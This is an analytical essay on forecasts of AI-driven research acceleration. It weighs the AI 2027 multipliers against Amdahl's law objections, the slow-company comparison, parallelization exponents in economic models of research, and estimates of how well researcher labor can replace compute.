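Some experiments take less time when AI models run faster. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that the fast mode could allow several rounds in one workday. This seems most plausible for experiments that consist mostly of a model writing or using tools. A run that trains a new model on the usual chips would take as long as before.

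In early 2024, Lifland wrote a simulation that models these delays explicitly. *Pseudocode for the model* describes ten research teams that draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has a potential gain in algorithmic efficiency and a duration for each of five stages: designing the experiment, designing the software, programming, running the experiment and analyzing the results. A team can have up to three experiments running at once. To choose a new one, it draws several candidates at random and takes the one with the largest gain relative to the working time required. Teams with better research taste draw more candidates.

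When a team finishes analyzing an experiment, the company's AI becomes more capable. This speeds up every stage except the run itself, though better monitoring can still shorten runs.

Suppose each experiment takes four weeks of a team's work and four weeks to run, and the team has room to run three at once. The team can prepare the next experiment while one runs, so it completes one every four weeks. If the team becomes 30 times as fast, its own work takes about a day per experiment, but each run still takes four weeks. It completes nearly three times as many experiments as before, and even infinite speed would not get it past three times. Any further gain would have to come from better choices of experiments, shorter runs or more room to run them.

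The numbers are illustrative, and the limit of three is an assumption that Lifland thought should probably rise over time. Lifland also set by hand how much each improvement in AI would speed up the other stages. The simulation is therefore not independent evidence for a multiplier of 25. It also keeps the number of teams at ten, so it can show the effect of faster researchers but not of a larger research staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach had promise but did not find time to explore it.

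### A month of work by 330,000 copies

In October 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher that think 57 times as fast as a person. In one month they do

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years

of thinking. If research could be divided perfectly, this would equal a team of 100 top researchers working for almost 16,000 years.

A parallelization penalty shrinks the total quickly. There are 3,300 times as many copies as people on the team of 100. If the extra copies made the team only 50 times faster (a parallel exponent of about 0.48), the month's work would equal 50 × 57 ÷ 12, or about 240 years of work by the 100 researchers. If copies beyond the first 100 added nothing, it would equal less than five years.

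The same copies at the same speed could thus do five years of a good team's work or 16,000 years of it, depending on how well they can divide the work. In all these cases, the company gets only one month's use of its chips for experiments.

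## The Amdahl's law objection and the replies to it

A common objection to multipliers as large as AI 2027's is that some parts of research will not speed up, and that those parts will then set the pace. People who make this objection usually cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

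1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. As s grows, the result approaches 1/(1 − p). If nine-tenths of a job speeds up, the job can never go more than ten times as fast, even if those nine-tenths take no time at all.

The idea comes from Amdahl (1967), a short conference paper with no equations by Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, who was defending single fast processors against machines that combined many of them. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but doubted they could cut it to a third of its size. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup would be 5 times in the first case and 7.5 times in the second, and Amdahl put the ceiling at five to seven times.

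Amdahl concluded that effort spent on speeding up parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. The same reasoning suggests that running more copies of an AI researcher would be of limited use unless each copy also worked faster.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied with results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics programs spent 0.4 to 0.8% of their time on serial work, so Amdahl's formula would limit them to speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Sandia measured 1,016 to 1,021. The difference came from the size of the problems. People with a bigger machine usually run a finer or longer simulation on it, and the extra work is almost all parallel. Gustafson therefore wanted engineers to hold the running time fixed and count how much more work the machine does. If N processors spend a share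 s′ of their time on serial work, the speedup by this measure is

N − (N − 1)s′

which keeps growing with N.

Research is not a fixed list of tasks either, so a company with more labor can take on different work. But more work is useful only if it brings more progress. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, interprets Gustafson's point to mean that more routine problems can be solved in the same time. A novel problem still takes as long as before if it has to wait for a person to think.

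### From 100 times faster coding to 5 times faster research

Amdahl's law applies most directly to the superhuman coder, which automates coding and leaves much of the other work to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster. The coder is at least 30 times as fast by definition, and they add something for its many copies and for its being as good as the best human coder instead of an average one. If nothing else about research changed, a total speedup of 5 would require

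(1 − p) + p/100 = 1/5, so p ≈ 0.81

Coding would have to take up 81% of the research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments. If it took up half, research would go just under twice as fast, and even an infinitely fast coder would make it only exactly twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland instead get to 5 from the ways a company could use cheap coding to learn more from each chip.

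| What cheap coding makes possible | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project most of the chips, because its next experiment is soon ready | × 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments, and more research that needs few chips, such as building complicated software around a model | × 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste: checking for bugs beforehand, watching runs overnight, stopping them early, keeping chips busier | × 1.2 to 2 |
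| Fancier experiments that test more variables at once or rule out more confounders | × 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical coders share | × 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor depends on how coding and computing interact. Suppose a company's best team has a fifth of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving the team all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If the team had a superhuman coder, they expect the extra chips would make it about 5 times as fast.

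Amdahl's formula can show where these numbers might come from. If the team spends 40% of its time running experiments, 40% coding and 20% discussing results and deciding what to try next, then five times the chips makes it

1 / (0.4/5 + 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 1.5

times as fast. Once coding takes almost no time, the same increase in chips makes the team 2.1 times as fast. It would get close to 5 only if the discussions took almost no time either, and the superhuman coder doesn't speed those up much. The range of 1.5 to 3 for the company as a whole is therefore easier to believe than the fivefold gain for one team. It also depends on some projects being worth much more than others, since the other teams have to give up their chips.

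None of the gains in the table comes from spending less time writing code, so coding need not be 81% of research for the estimate of 5 to be right. The estimate could still be wrong, but the share of time that researchers spend coding is not evidence against it.

People can also become the bottleneck when they have so much coding to direct. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, uses Amdahl's law to argue that extra agents will soon stop helping. A researcher gains a lot from 3 or 4 agents, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. Lambert expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments.

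Something similar has already happened at the AI company Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic describes this as a signature of Amdahl's law. But its model Claude now also checks proposed changes for bugs before they are merged, so part of the reviewing is speeding up too. Amdahl had noticed the same pattern in computers, where designers had kept getting past bottlenecks in ways that were hard to foresee.

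### Newman's argument

AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up research fivefold, and that later milestones would speed it up by as much as 2,000 times. Steve Newman, a software engineer, doubted that any company could remove enough bottlenecks to reach 2,000. His *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) begins with the forecast's calculation that more than a century of human work would fit into a few years.

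The argument also depends on how varied AI research is. Besides designing and running experiments, people collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and try models out informally. As companies train models for more fields, they will probably also need experts in areas such as law or business. Newman expects some of these activities to be harder to automate than others, and doubts that a company can always work around the slow ones. For example, if nobody can reliably judge a model's answers on a subjective task, faster progress elsewhere may do little to improve them. A very large overall speedup would therefore require nearly every activity to speed up.

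In the discussion under the post, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. An AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but no real help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. The same calculation gives the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed at each of AI 2027's milestones if everything else took no time.

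| Multiplier | Most work that can stay at human speed | Out of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 8 hours |
| 25 | 4% | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 250 | 0.4% | About 10 minutes |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

Newman compared the 2,000 figure to a stock priced for perfection. He wrote that, in practice, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

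One commenter suggested that the law could also favor the AIs. Suppose 199 activities would each take people a year and one would take them 100 years. An AI half as fast as people at the short ones but 100 times as fast at the long one could finish everything in two years by doing them in parallel. Newman answered that for this to apply, human research would have to depend on one very long task that can't be divided, and asked what that task was.

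### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a simpler version of the objection in the forecast. They imagined an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but can't help run them, and running them takes half of researchers' time. Under Amdahl's law, a company using this AI could run at most twice as many experiments, but the law doesn't limit how much researchers learn from each one. If each experiment were worth three of the old ones, progress could be up to six times as fast.

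This shows that a task's share of researchers' time does not cap progress. Amdahl's law limits how quickly people can finish a given set of tasks, but a company with better taste would be doing different tasks. The reply works only where better choices can make up for the slow activity. Newman objected that research progress is not simply the number of experiments times their quality, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AIs would probably develop well after they could run experiments.

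Lifland agreed that this was a more sophisticated objection than the one the forecast had addressed. But he expected the two skills to arrive closer together, and he saw research taste as one fairly general skill that would help in most areas. In that case, the speedup depends mainly on how far taste can rise above the best human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that there is room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement, based on the large differences they see between human researchers. Much of the answer to Newman depends on this guess, which nobody has been able to test.

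### An AI with no human bottlenecks

Ryan Greenblatt gave a reply that does not depend on taste in the discussion under Newman's post. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times as fast. Even if it were no better than people at Newman's last ten activities, and extra copies were no use for them, it would still do them 30 times as fast. The limit would then be

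1 / (0.01/30) = 3,000

instead of 100. This is close to Amdahl's own case for faster processors, since only serial speed can shorten work that nobody can divide.

AI 2027's multiplier for this milestone is 25, lower than the AI's 30-fold speed advantage. If research needed only labor, researchers 30 times as fast would make progress 30 times as fast, even without extra copies. Tasks that are hard to automate therefore can't explain the shortfall. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute it to experiments' need for chips.

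Higher speed also loosens the Amdahl's law limit at the later milestones. Greenblatt notes that by the time AI 2027's multiplier reaches 1,000, the AIs run at 100 times human speed. At that speed, a multiplier of 2,000 needs a further factor of 20 from better skills and more copies. As much as 5% of the work could then gain from speed but not from skills or copies, whereas only 0.05% could stay at human speed.

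Greenblatt also asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast and working on pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematicians, like AI researchers, do many different things, but the copies could do all of them. Anyone arguing that AI research can't speed up this much therefore has to identify something it needs that mathematics doesn't, such as compute for experiments. Greenblatt thinks compute could be a very important limit. He also suspects AI 2027's multipliers are too high, although he thinks some of its estimates of how long human-only research would take are too long.

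Newman replied that AIs might be incompetent at some tasks for a long time, and that many very fast AIs that choose experiments poorly would not be worth much. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but said such AIs would not yet be superhuman AI researchers. In his view, Newman was really doubting how soon anyone could build one.

Much then depends on what the milestone includes. Greenblatt expected a superhuman AI researcher to be at least competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. One of the forecast's authors allowed for a few weaknesses, as long as the AI could still do the whole job 30 times as fast. Lifland included everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research abilities, but preferred to treat data collection separately.

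Some physical work also falls outside the definition. One commenter pointed out that large training runs need technicians to replace broken chips, fix cables and deal with overheating, which an AI without a body cannot do. If such work made up 1% of the total, it would again limit the speedup to 100 times. That limit would matter much less for a multiplier of 25, and a company can hire more technicians.

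After this exchange, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AIs had reached these milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, when the forecast meant nearly everyone who helps to build better models. With the broader definition, he thought the milestones might take longer to reach. He still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, but he had no strong evidence against them and said his intuition might be wrong. He wanted to know how quickly AIs would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. He also wondered whether a company could keep accelerating with roughly fixed supplies of chips, real-world data and human experts. As far as he knew, nobody had published a full list of the work that goes into a new model.

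The objection is therefore strongest before the superhuman AI researcher exists. A superhuman coder still needs people to choose and interpret experiments, and AI 2027's multiplier rises from 5 to 25 while AIs may still lack some research skills. If one missing skill kept the multiplier at 5 until then, four years of human work would take almost ten months instead of the forecast's four or so, which would lengthen the one-year takeoff by about half. The delay could be much longer if people needed far more than four years to work out how to teach the missing skill.

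*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this stage formally. In the model, tasks that only people can do limit research no matter how much AI labor there is, and the limit rises as AIs take over more of those tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

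### The slow company

In their slow-company comparison, Greenblatt and Lifland examine large multipliers in reverse by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less skilled. They compare three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
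| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company that has hired quickly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years mean that its researchers think 50 times as fast. It has the same calendar year and the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp. SlowCorp is the opposite case, in which everyone thinks at a fiftieth of the normal speed.

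Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp is at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. If so, AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Chan and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, saying that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

To allow for the parallelization penalty, Greenblatt treats the fivefold increase in staff from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and the 50-fold increase to AutomatedCorp as about equally valuable. This corresponds to a parallel exponent of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger:

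5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Including the difference in speed, each step multiplies effective labor by about 160, before counting the researchers' skill. An exponent of 0.3 penalizes added staff harshly. AI 2027's own numbers imply an exponent of about 0.56, at which 50 times the staff would supply about 9 times the effort.

The disputed assumption is that equal proportional increases in labor bring equal proportional gains in progress. If 160 times the labor brings 10 times the progress, progress grows roughly as labor to the power of 0.46. The argument assumes that this power stays about the same above today's level of labor. If it were half as large above that level, AutomatedCorp would progress only 3.2 times as fast as NormalCorp, even though NormalCorp progressed 10 times as fast as SlowCorp.

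### Where the comparison could be lopsided

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why losing labor might hurt more than gaining it would help. A week is short for people, who need time to get started and switch between tasks. Greenblatt therefore expects the cut from a year to a week to be harsher than the cut from 50 years to one, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The changes in skill are also unequal, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers while AutomatedCorp only gets more people as good as the best. If a few exceptional people produce most of the progress, losing them would slow research more than adding others like them would speed it up. A symmetric AutomatedCorp would need researchers well above the best human level, which Greenblatt avoided because it would be harder to imagine.

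Commenters on the slow-company post objected that today's methods are not designed for SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500. SlowCorp could not finish a normal pre-training run in its week. If AI research had developed under those conditions, companies would have automated the tuning of models and made training runs far more parallel. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less. AutomatedCorp also has an unfamiliar balance of labor and chips, but its staff have 50 years of thinking time to adapt.

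This weakens the 10x estimate, because SlowCorp's imagined failure comes partly from suddenly having the wrong methods. The fairer comparison is with a SlowCorp that had time to adapt, but the commenter who proposed it did not know how fast that company would be. Another commenter had trouble setting aside a hardware limit, since ten times the chips will not usually finish a training run in a tenth of the time. The post asks readers to ignore this limit, but their guesses about SlowCorp may still include it.

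The longest dispute was about compute. Greenblatt doubts that companies already have about as much labor as their chips can use, because labor still matters after compute has grown more than ten-million-fold. One commenter replied that the relevant measure might be the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since experiments on models as small as GPT-2 might never have produced methods such as tool use and training on human feedback. That number may not have risen much, because the largest runs grew too.

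Greenblatt thought AutomatedCorp could get around this by aiming for a smaller final model. If its largest training run were 1,000 times smaller, it could run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might quickly make up. The commenter agreed that this was plausible. The strategy works only if smaller models can still show which methods are worth using, and one person argued in reply that companies test new methods near full size because so many fail when scaled up.

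Another commenter accepted the general argument but thought a 10x speedup more likely than 20x. A thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the difficulty of combining their results could grow faster than the number of groups. One reply was that the AIs are also 50 times as fast, which avoids this problem. Even with a pessimistic parallel exponent of 0.4, the extra staff would help about as much as a fivefold increase in speed.

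### What symmetry can establish

Greenblatt's case for symmetry does not require the two steps to be exactly alike. He imagines aliens who have as much compute as we do, but who think at a fiftieth of our speed and whose researchers are as good as our median ones. Their normal company would resemble SlowCorp, and their automated company would resemble our NormalCorp. They would be wrong to argue that they already had enough labor and that more would hardly help. We should not assume that this argument works better for us without a particular reason to think that returns fall off at our own level of labor.

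This is a good reply to someone who expects SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do little better than NormalCorp, but has no reason for the difference. Someone who expects both companies to perform much like NormalCorp has no such difference to explain. Symmetry also can't establish the 20x figure, because that figure depends on a guess about SlowCorp, which is as imaginary as AutomatedCorp. Returns to labor must fall off somewhere, as Greenblatt accepts, and finding out where would take experiments that vary the amount of labor.

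The Slack poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for the effect of speed provides a rough check. Its median answers were that research would go 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of the compute. Researchers who were ten times slower would have ten times the compute for each hour of their work, so they would progress at 1.18/10 of the normal pace, a slowdown of about 8.5x. Researchers who were ten times faster would have a tenth of the compute per hour of work, so they would progress at 10 × 0.6, or 6 times the normal pace. With the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred for leading AI companies, the gain would be 4x. The poll produced only six estimates per question, but they suggest that a tenfold increase in researchers' speed would still accelerate research a lot, though by a smaller factor than a tenfold decrease would slow it.

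The slow-company argument is less informative about copies because it changes speed, numbers and skill together. With the exponent of 0.3 and skill left aside, the extra staff account for a factor of about 2 in the 20x estimate, or 1.7 if the total is 10x. Both are below the factor of 3 in AI 2027, even though AutomatedCorp multiplies its staff by 50 instead of 30. But Greenblatt included the harsh exponent to make the comparison fair, so this low value for copies is an assumption of the argument.

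## Estimates of diminishing returns in economic models of research

The slow-company comparison assumes an exponent for extra staff instead of estimating one. Economists have used such exponents since the 1990s to describe how research drives growth, and most forecasts of self-improving AI now use their equation.

### The standard equation

In the version that Tadepalli uses, technology grows at the rate

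g = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, for instance how much an AI company can get out of a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and δ is a constant. The parallel exponent λ sets the loss from duplicated work, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find, so each time A doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β if effort stays the same.

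Tadepalli traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. A common example of duplicated effort is a patent race, in which several companies run similar research programs but only the first to succeed gets the patent, so each new entrant adds less than the last. A single AI company can stop its own teams from racing each other, which is one reason to be careful about applying exponents for whole economies to one company.

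The two exponents take effect on different timescales. Duplication begins as soon as more people join, whereas ideas get harder to find only as researchers use up the easy ones. If a company suddenly had 30 times as many researchers, its technology would be the same the next morning, so only λ would determine how much faster it progressed at first. AI 2027's multiplier likewise compares rates of progress at the same level of technology.

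Research staffs usually grow gradually, though, and then the two effects are hard to tell apart. Growth can stay steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

λ × growth of effort = β × growth of technology

Growth data therefore give the ratio of λ to β but neither exponent by itself. In Tadepalli's figures, staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Very different pairs of exponents fit this history equally well.

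| λ | β that fits the same history | Immediate gain from 30 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 30x |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 5.5x |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.3x |

An estimate of β is therefore meaningful only together with the λ it assumes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a β of 3.1 for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated by assuming no duplication. The paper's own forecast uses a λ of 3/4, which would imply a β of about 2.3 for the same history.

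The ratio is enough to estimate whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating, because that depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings, just above the 1 needed for acceleration, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The calculation divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, so it doesn't need a value for λ. But the ratio doesn't determine how much faster research would go on the day a company first runs its AI researchers.

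To separate the exponents, someone would have to vary the number of researchers working on the same problem for the same length of time. Trammell suggests doing this with growing populations of AI agents. Greenblatt recommended looking at what economists typically find, but economists have reached little agreement. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier estimates of the duplication effect because they varied so much that its size was hard to judge.

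The equation also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This matters less for AI 2027's estimate of the value of copies, because each copy is as good as the company's best researcher.

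### The exponents that forecasters use

Davidson and Houlden's forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, has the clearest separation between duplication and scarce chips. They set λ at 0.6. They also assume that half of software progress comes from labor and half from experiment compute, which gives labor a further exponent of 0.5. Thirty times as many researchers then multiply progress by

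30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8

and researchers who are 30 times as fast multiply it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together these changes make software progress 15 times as fast.

AI 2027's figures for the same changes are 3 and 7, which multiply to 21. The two forecasts agree closely on copies, but neither has much evidence for its number. Davidson and Houlden write of λ, "We're not aware of good evidence about the value of this parameter". Their range for the combined exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, so 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7.

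Their 15x also depends on not applying the parallelization penalty to speed. The equation behind their main simulation has no separate term for speed, so 900 times the labor would give only 900^0.3, or 7.7. A commenter on an earlier model of Davidson's objected to a similar omission. If an AI takes over coding and the same number of researchers can work twice as fast, the commenter argued, the penalty should not apply, because no one has joined the project.

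After comparing several methods, Davidson and Houlden settled on a speedup of 8x, with a range from 2x to 32x. They chose a cautious figure, partly because weaker AIs would already have found some of the easy improvements. The AI researchers in their model are also only as good as the people they replace. By a rough calculation, the model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

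Other forecasters use lower exponents. The AI Futures Model, the successor to AI 2027's forecast, has a λ of 0.5 for coding labor. Greenblatt has used 0.4, about the harshest penalty he had heard of, which he believed came from studies of software engineering. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR who built a simpler forecasting model, estimates 0.1 to 0.3.

| Exponent | Source | Already includes scarce compute? | 30 times the copies | 50 times | 1,000 times |
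|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | No | 13x | 19x | 178x |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden, labor only | No | 7.7x | 10x | 63x |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Model, coding only | No | 5.5x | 7.1x | 32x |
| 0.4 | Greenblatt's harshest | No | 3.9x | 4.8x | 16x |
| 0.3 | Davidson and Houlden, with compute; top of Kwa's range | Yes; probably for Kwa | 2.8x | 3.2x | 7.9x |
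| 0.1 | Bottom of Kwa's range | Probably | 1.4x | 1.5x | 2.0x |

The first four rows show effective labor, and the last two show research progress. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from mixing these up. If labor accounts for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the first four exponents must be halved to describe progress. Thirty times as many copies would then speed up research by 3.6, 2.8, 2.3 and 2.0 times. AI 2027's factor of 3 is toward the top of this range, though its own λ of about 0.56 is in the middle of the four exponents.

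The choice of exponent matters more for larger workforces. With the same halving, 1,000 times the copies would speed up research by a factor of 13 at a λ of 0.75 but only 4 at 0.4. Nobody has tested whether one exponent holds over such a wide range.

The exponent also affects how quickly progress speeds up after the initial jump. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, each doubling of cumulative research doubles software 1.2 times. With their combined exponent of 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. With an exponent of 0.6, it would take about 7% less. A higher exponent would also make a slowdown sharper if software doubled less than once per doubling of cumulative research.

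### Coders, chips and taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model applies its exponent to coding alone. It divides coding into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. People and the chips that run AI coders go wherever they help most, but extra work on one task makes up poorly for too little work on another. The total, measured as an equivalent number of human coders, then passes through the exponent:

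serial coding labor = (parallel coding labor)^0.5

For example, the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the AIs available around the start of 2026 helped as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. By this formula, that is the same as making the original engineers 1.3 times as fast.

The model then combines serial coding labor with experiment compute to calculate how fast the company can run experiments. Compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as many chips count as only 10^0.65, or about 4.5, times as many. Labor can only partly replace chips, so even unlimited coding labor would multiply the rate of progress by a finite factor. The project's 90% interval for that factor is 2 to 201.

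If the limit is 20, the geometric mean of its range of 2 to 201, and labor replaces chips as well as the model's central setting assumes, 30 times as many coders would speed up experiments by a factor of 1.8. Coders who were 30 times as fast would speed them up by a factor of 2.9. Both changes together would give 4.3, close to the 5x that AI 2027 assigns to its superhuman coder. Across the full range of limits, however, the speedup from 30 times as many coders alone would vary from 1.2 to 2.5.

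Finally, the model multiplies the rate of experiments by the company's research taste. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AIs replace the people whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains, so adding identical copies doesn't raise it. In AI 2027's longer list of gains, having many AIs improved taste by 2 to 8 times, but in the newer model more copies help only by supplying more coding labor.

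Additional copies matter less and less once coding is automated, because experiment compute limits what further coding can achieve and most of the acceleration comes from better research taste. The parallel exponent therefore has little influence on the later part of the forecast.

### Why the newer forecast is slower

The AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median. It attributes most of the change from AI 2027 to a new estimate of how quickly AIs improve at research taste, based on how fast AIs had passed through the human range on various measures. In AI 2027, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste were improving. Only 17% of simulations have doublings that shorten as quickly as AI 2027's did. Fast takeoffs are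 more common than that because the newer model also lets the company's compute grow.

Parallelization therefore explains little of the slower takeoff. It may have contributed more to the delay in the forecast date for the superhuman coder, which is now about three to five years later. The project attributes about two years of a five-year delay to AIs speeding up research less before that milestone, and about one year to counting experiment compute as an input. It doesn't list the parallelization penalty as a separate cause.

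Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland raised the probability of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%. One reason is that the model leaves out the possibility that a company with abundant labor would shift to research that needs fewer chips. The AI 2027 forecast had counted this shift among the benefits of a larger workforce, so the two forecasts differ partly over what companies would do with their extra copies.

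### Could the penalty be milder for AIs?

Davidson has argued that exponents based on human research overstate the diminishing returns from adding AI copies. A field that grows quickly has to hire people less suited to it, which lowers the average quality of its researchers, but each copy of an AI is as good as the last. If the human data include this decline in quality, some of the shortfall that λ describes would not apply to AIs.

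Measuring research effort in money causes a similar problem, because salaries rise as a field attracts more funding. Doubling the spending therefore buys less than twice the labor, which looks like a parallelization penalty even if the additional researchers don't slow anyone down. A company copying its own AIs would not bid up wages, though it might bid up the price of chips.

Both points are good reasons to expect the human exponents to be too low, but neither accounts for the possibility that copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and thinks today's AI teams are much less varied than human teams of the same size. Better training could make AI teams more varied, but for now the lack of variety could cancel some or all of the advantage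 Davidson describes.

Davidson also notes that a severe penalty would make running fewer copies at higher speed more valuable. At a λ of 0.5, running one-thirtieth as many copies at 30 times the speed would increase effective labor more than fivefold, before counting the output that chips lose when they run each copy faster.

### How well labor can replace chips

Davidson and Houlden halve the exponent by relying on an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a company can replace a scarce input with another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company increases its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.

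The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually stops progress from speeding up. Above 1, they are substitutes, and labor alone can keep increasing progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1, so each doubling of effective labor raises progress by the same proportion, however scarce chips become.

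Models usually combine the inputs with a formula that keeps σ constant:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute, L is effective labor after any parallelization penalty, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens when compute stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Gain from 30 times the effective labor | Gain from unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
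| 0.5 | 1.9x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 3.2x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 4.1x | 32x |
| 0.87 | 4.4x | 88x |
| 1 | 5.5x | No limit |
| 2.58 | 12x | No limit |

Varying σ between 0.71 and 1 only moderately changes the effect of a thirtyfold increase in effective labor. The value of σ matters far more for AI 2027's later multipliers of 250 and 2,000, although those come mostly from better research taste.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how far the companies shifted toward compute as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

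They then accounted for the growing size of AI models. A company may need experiments close to the size of its largest models, and those experiments have become more expensive even though each calculation costs less. When they replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

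The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. They acknowledge that this assumption essentially holds the number of large experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also means that once they control for training compute, only headcount varies in the ratio they are trying to explain. Their headcounts include operations and product staff, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job postings and similar sources.

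Changing what counts as compute thus changes the result from strong substitutes to near-perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which definition is right. They conclude that if the inputs are complements, an explosion driven by software alone would require improvements to get easier to find as technology advances, which they find fairly implausible.

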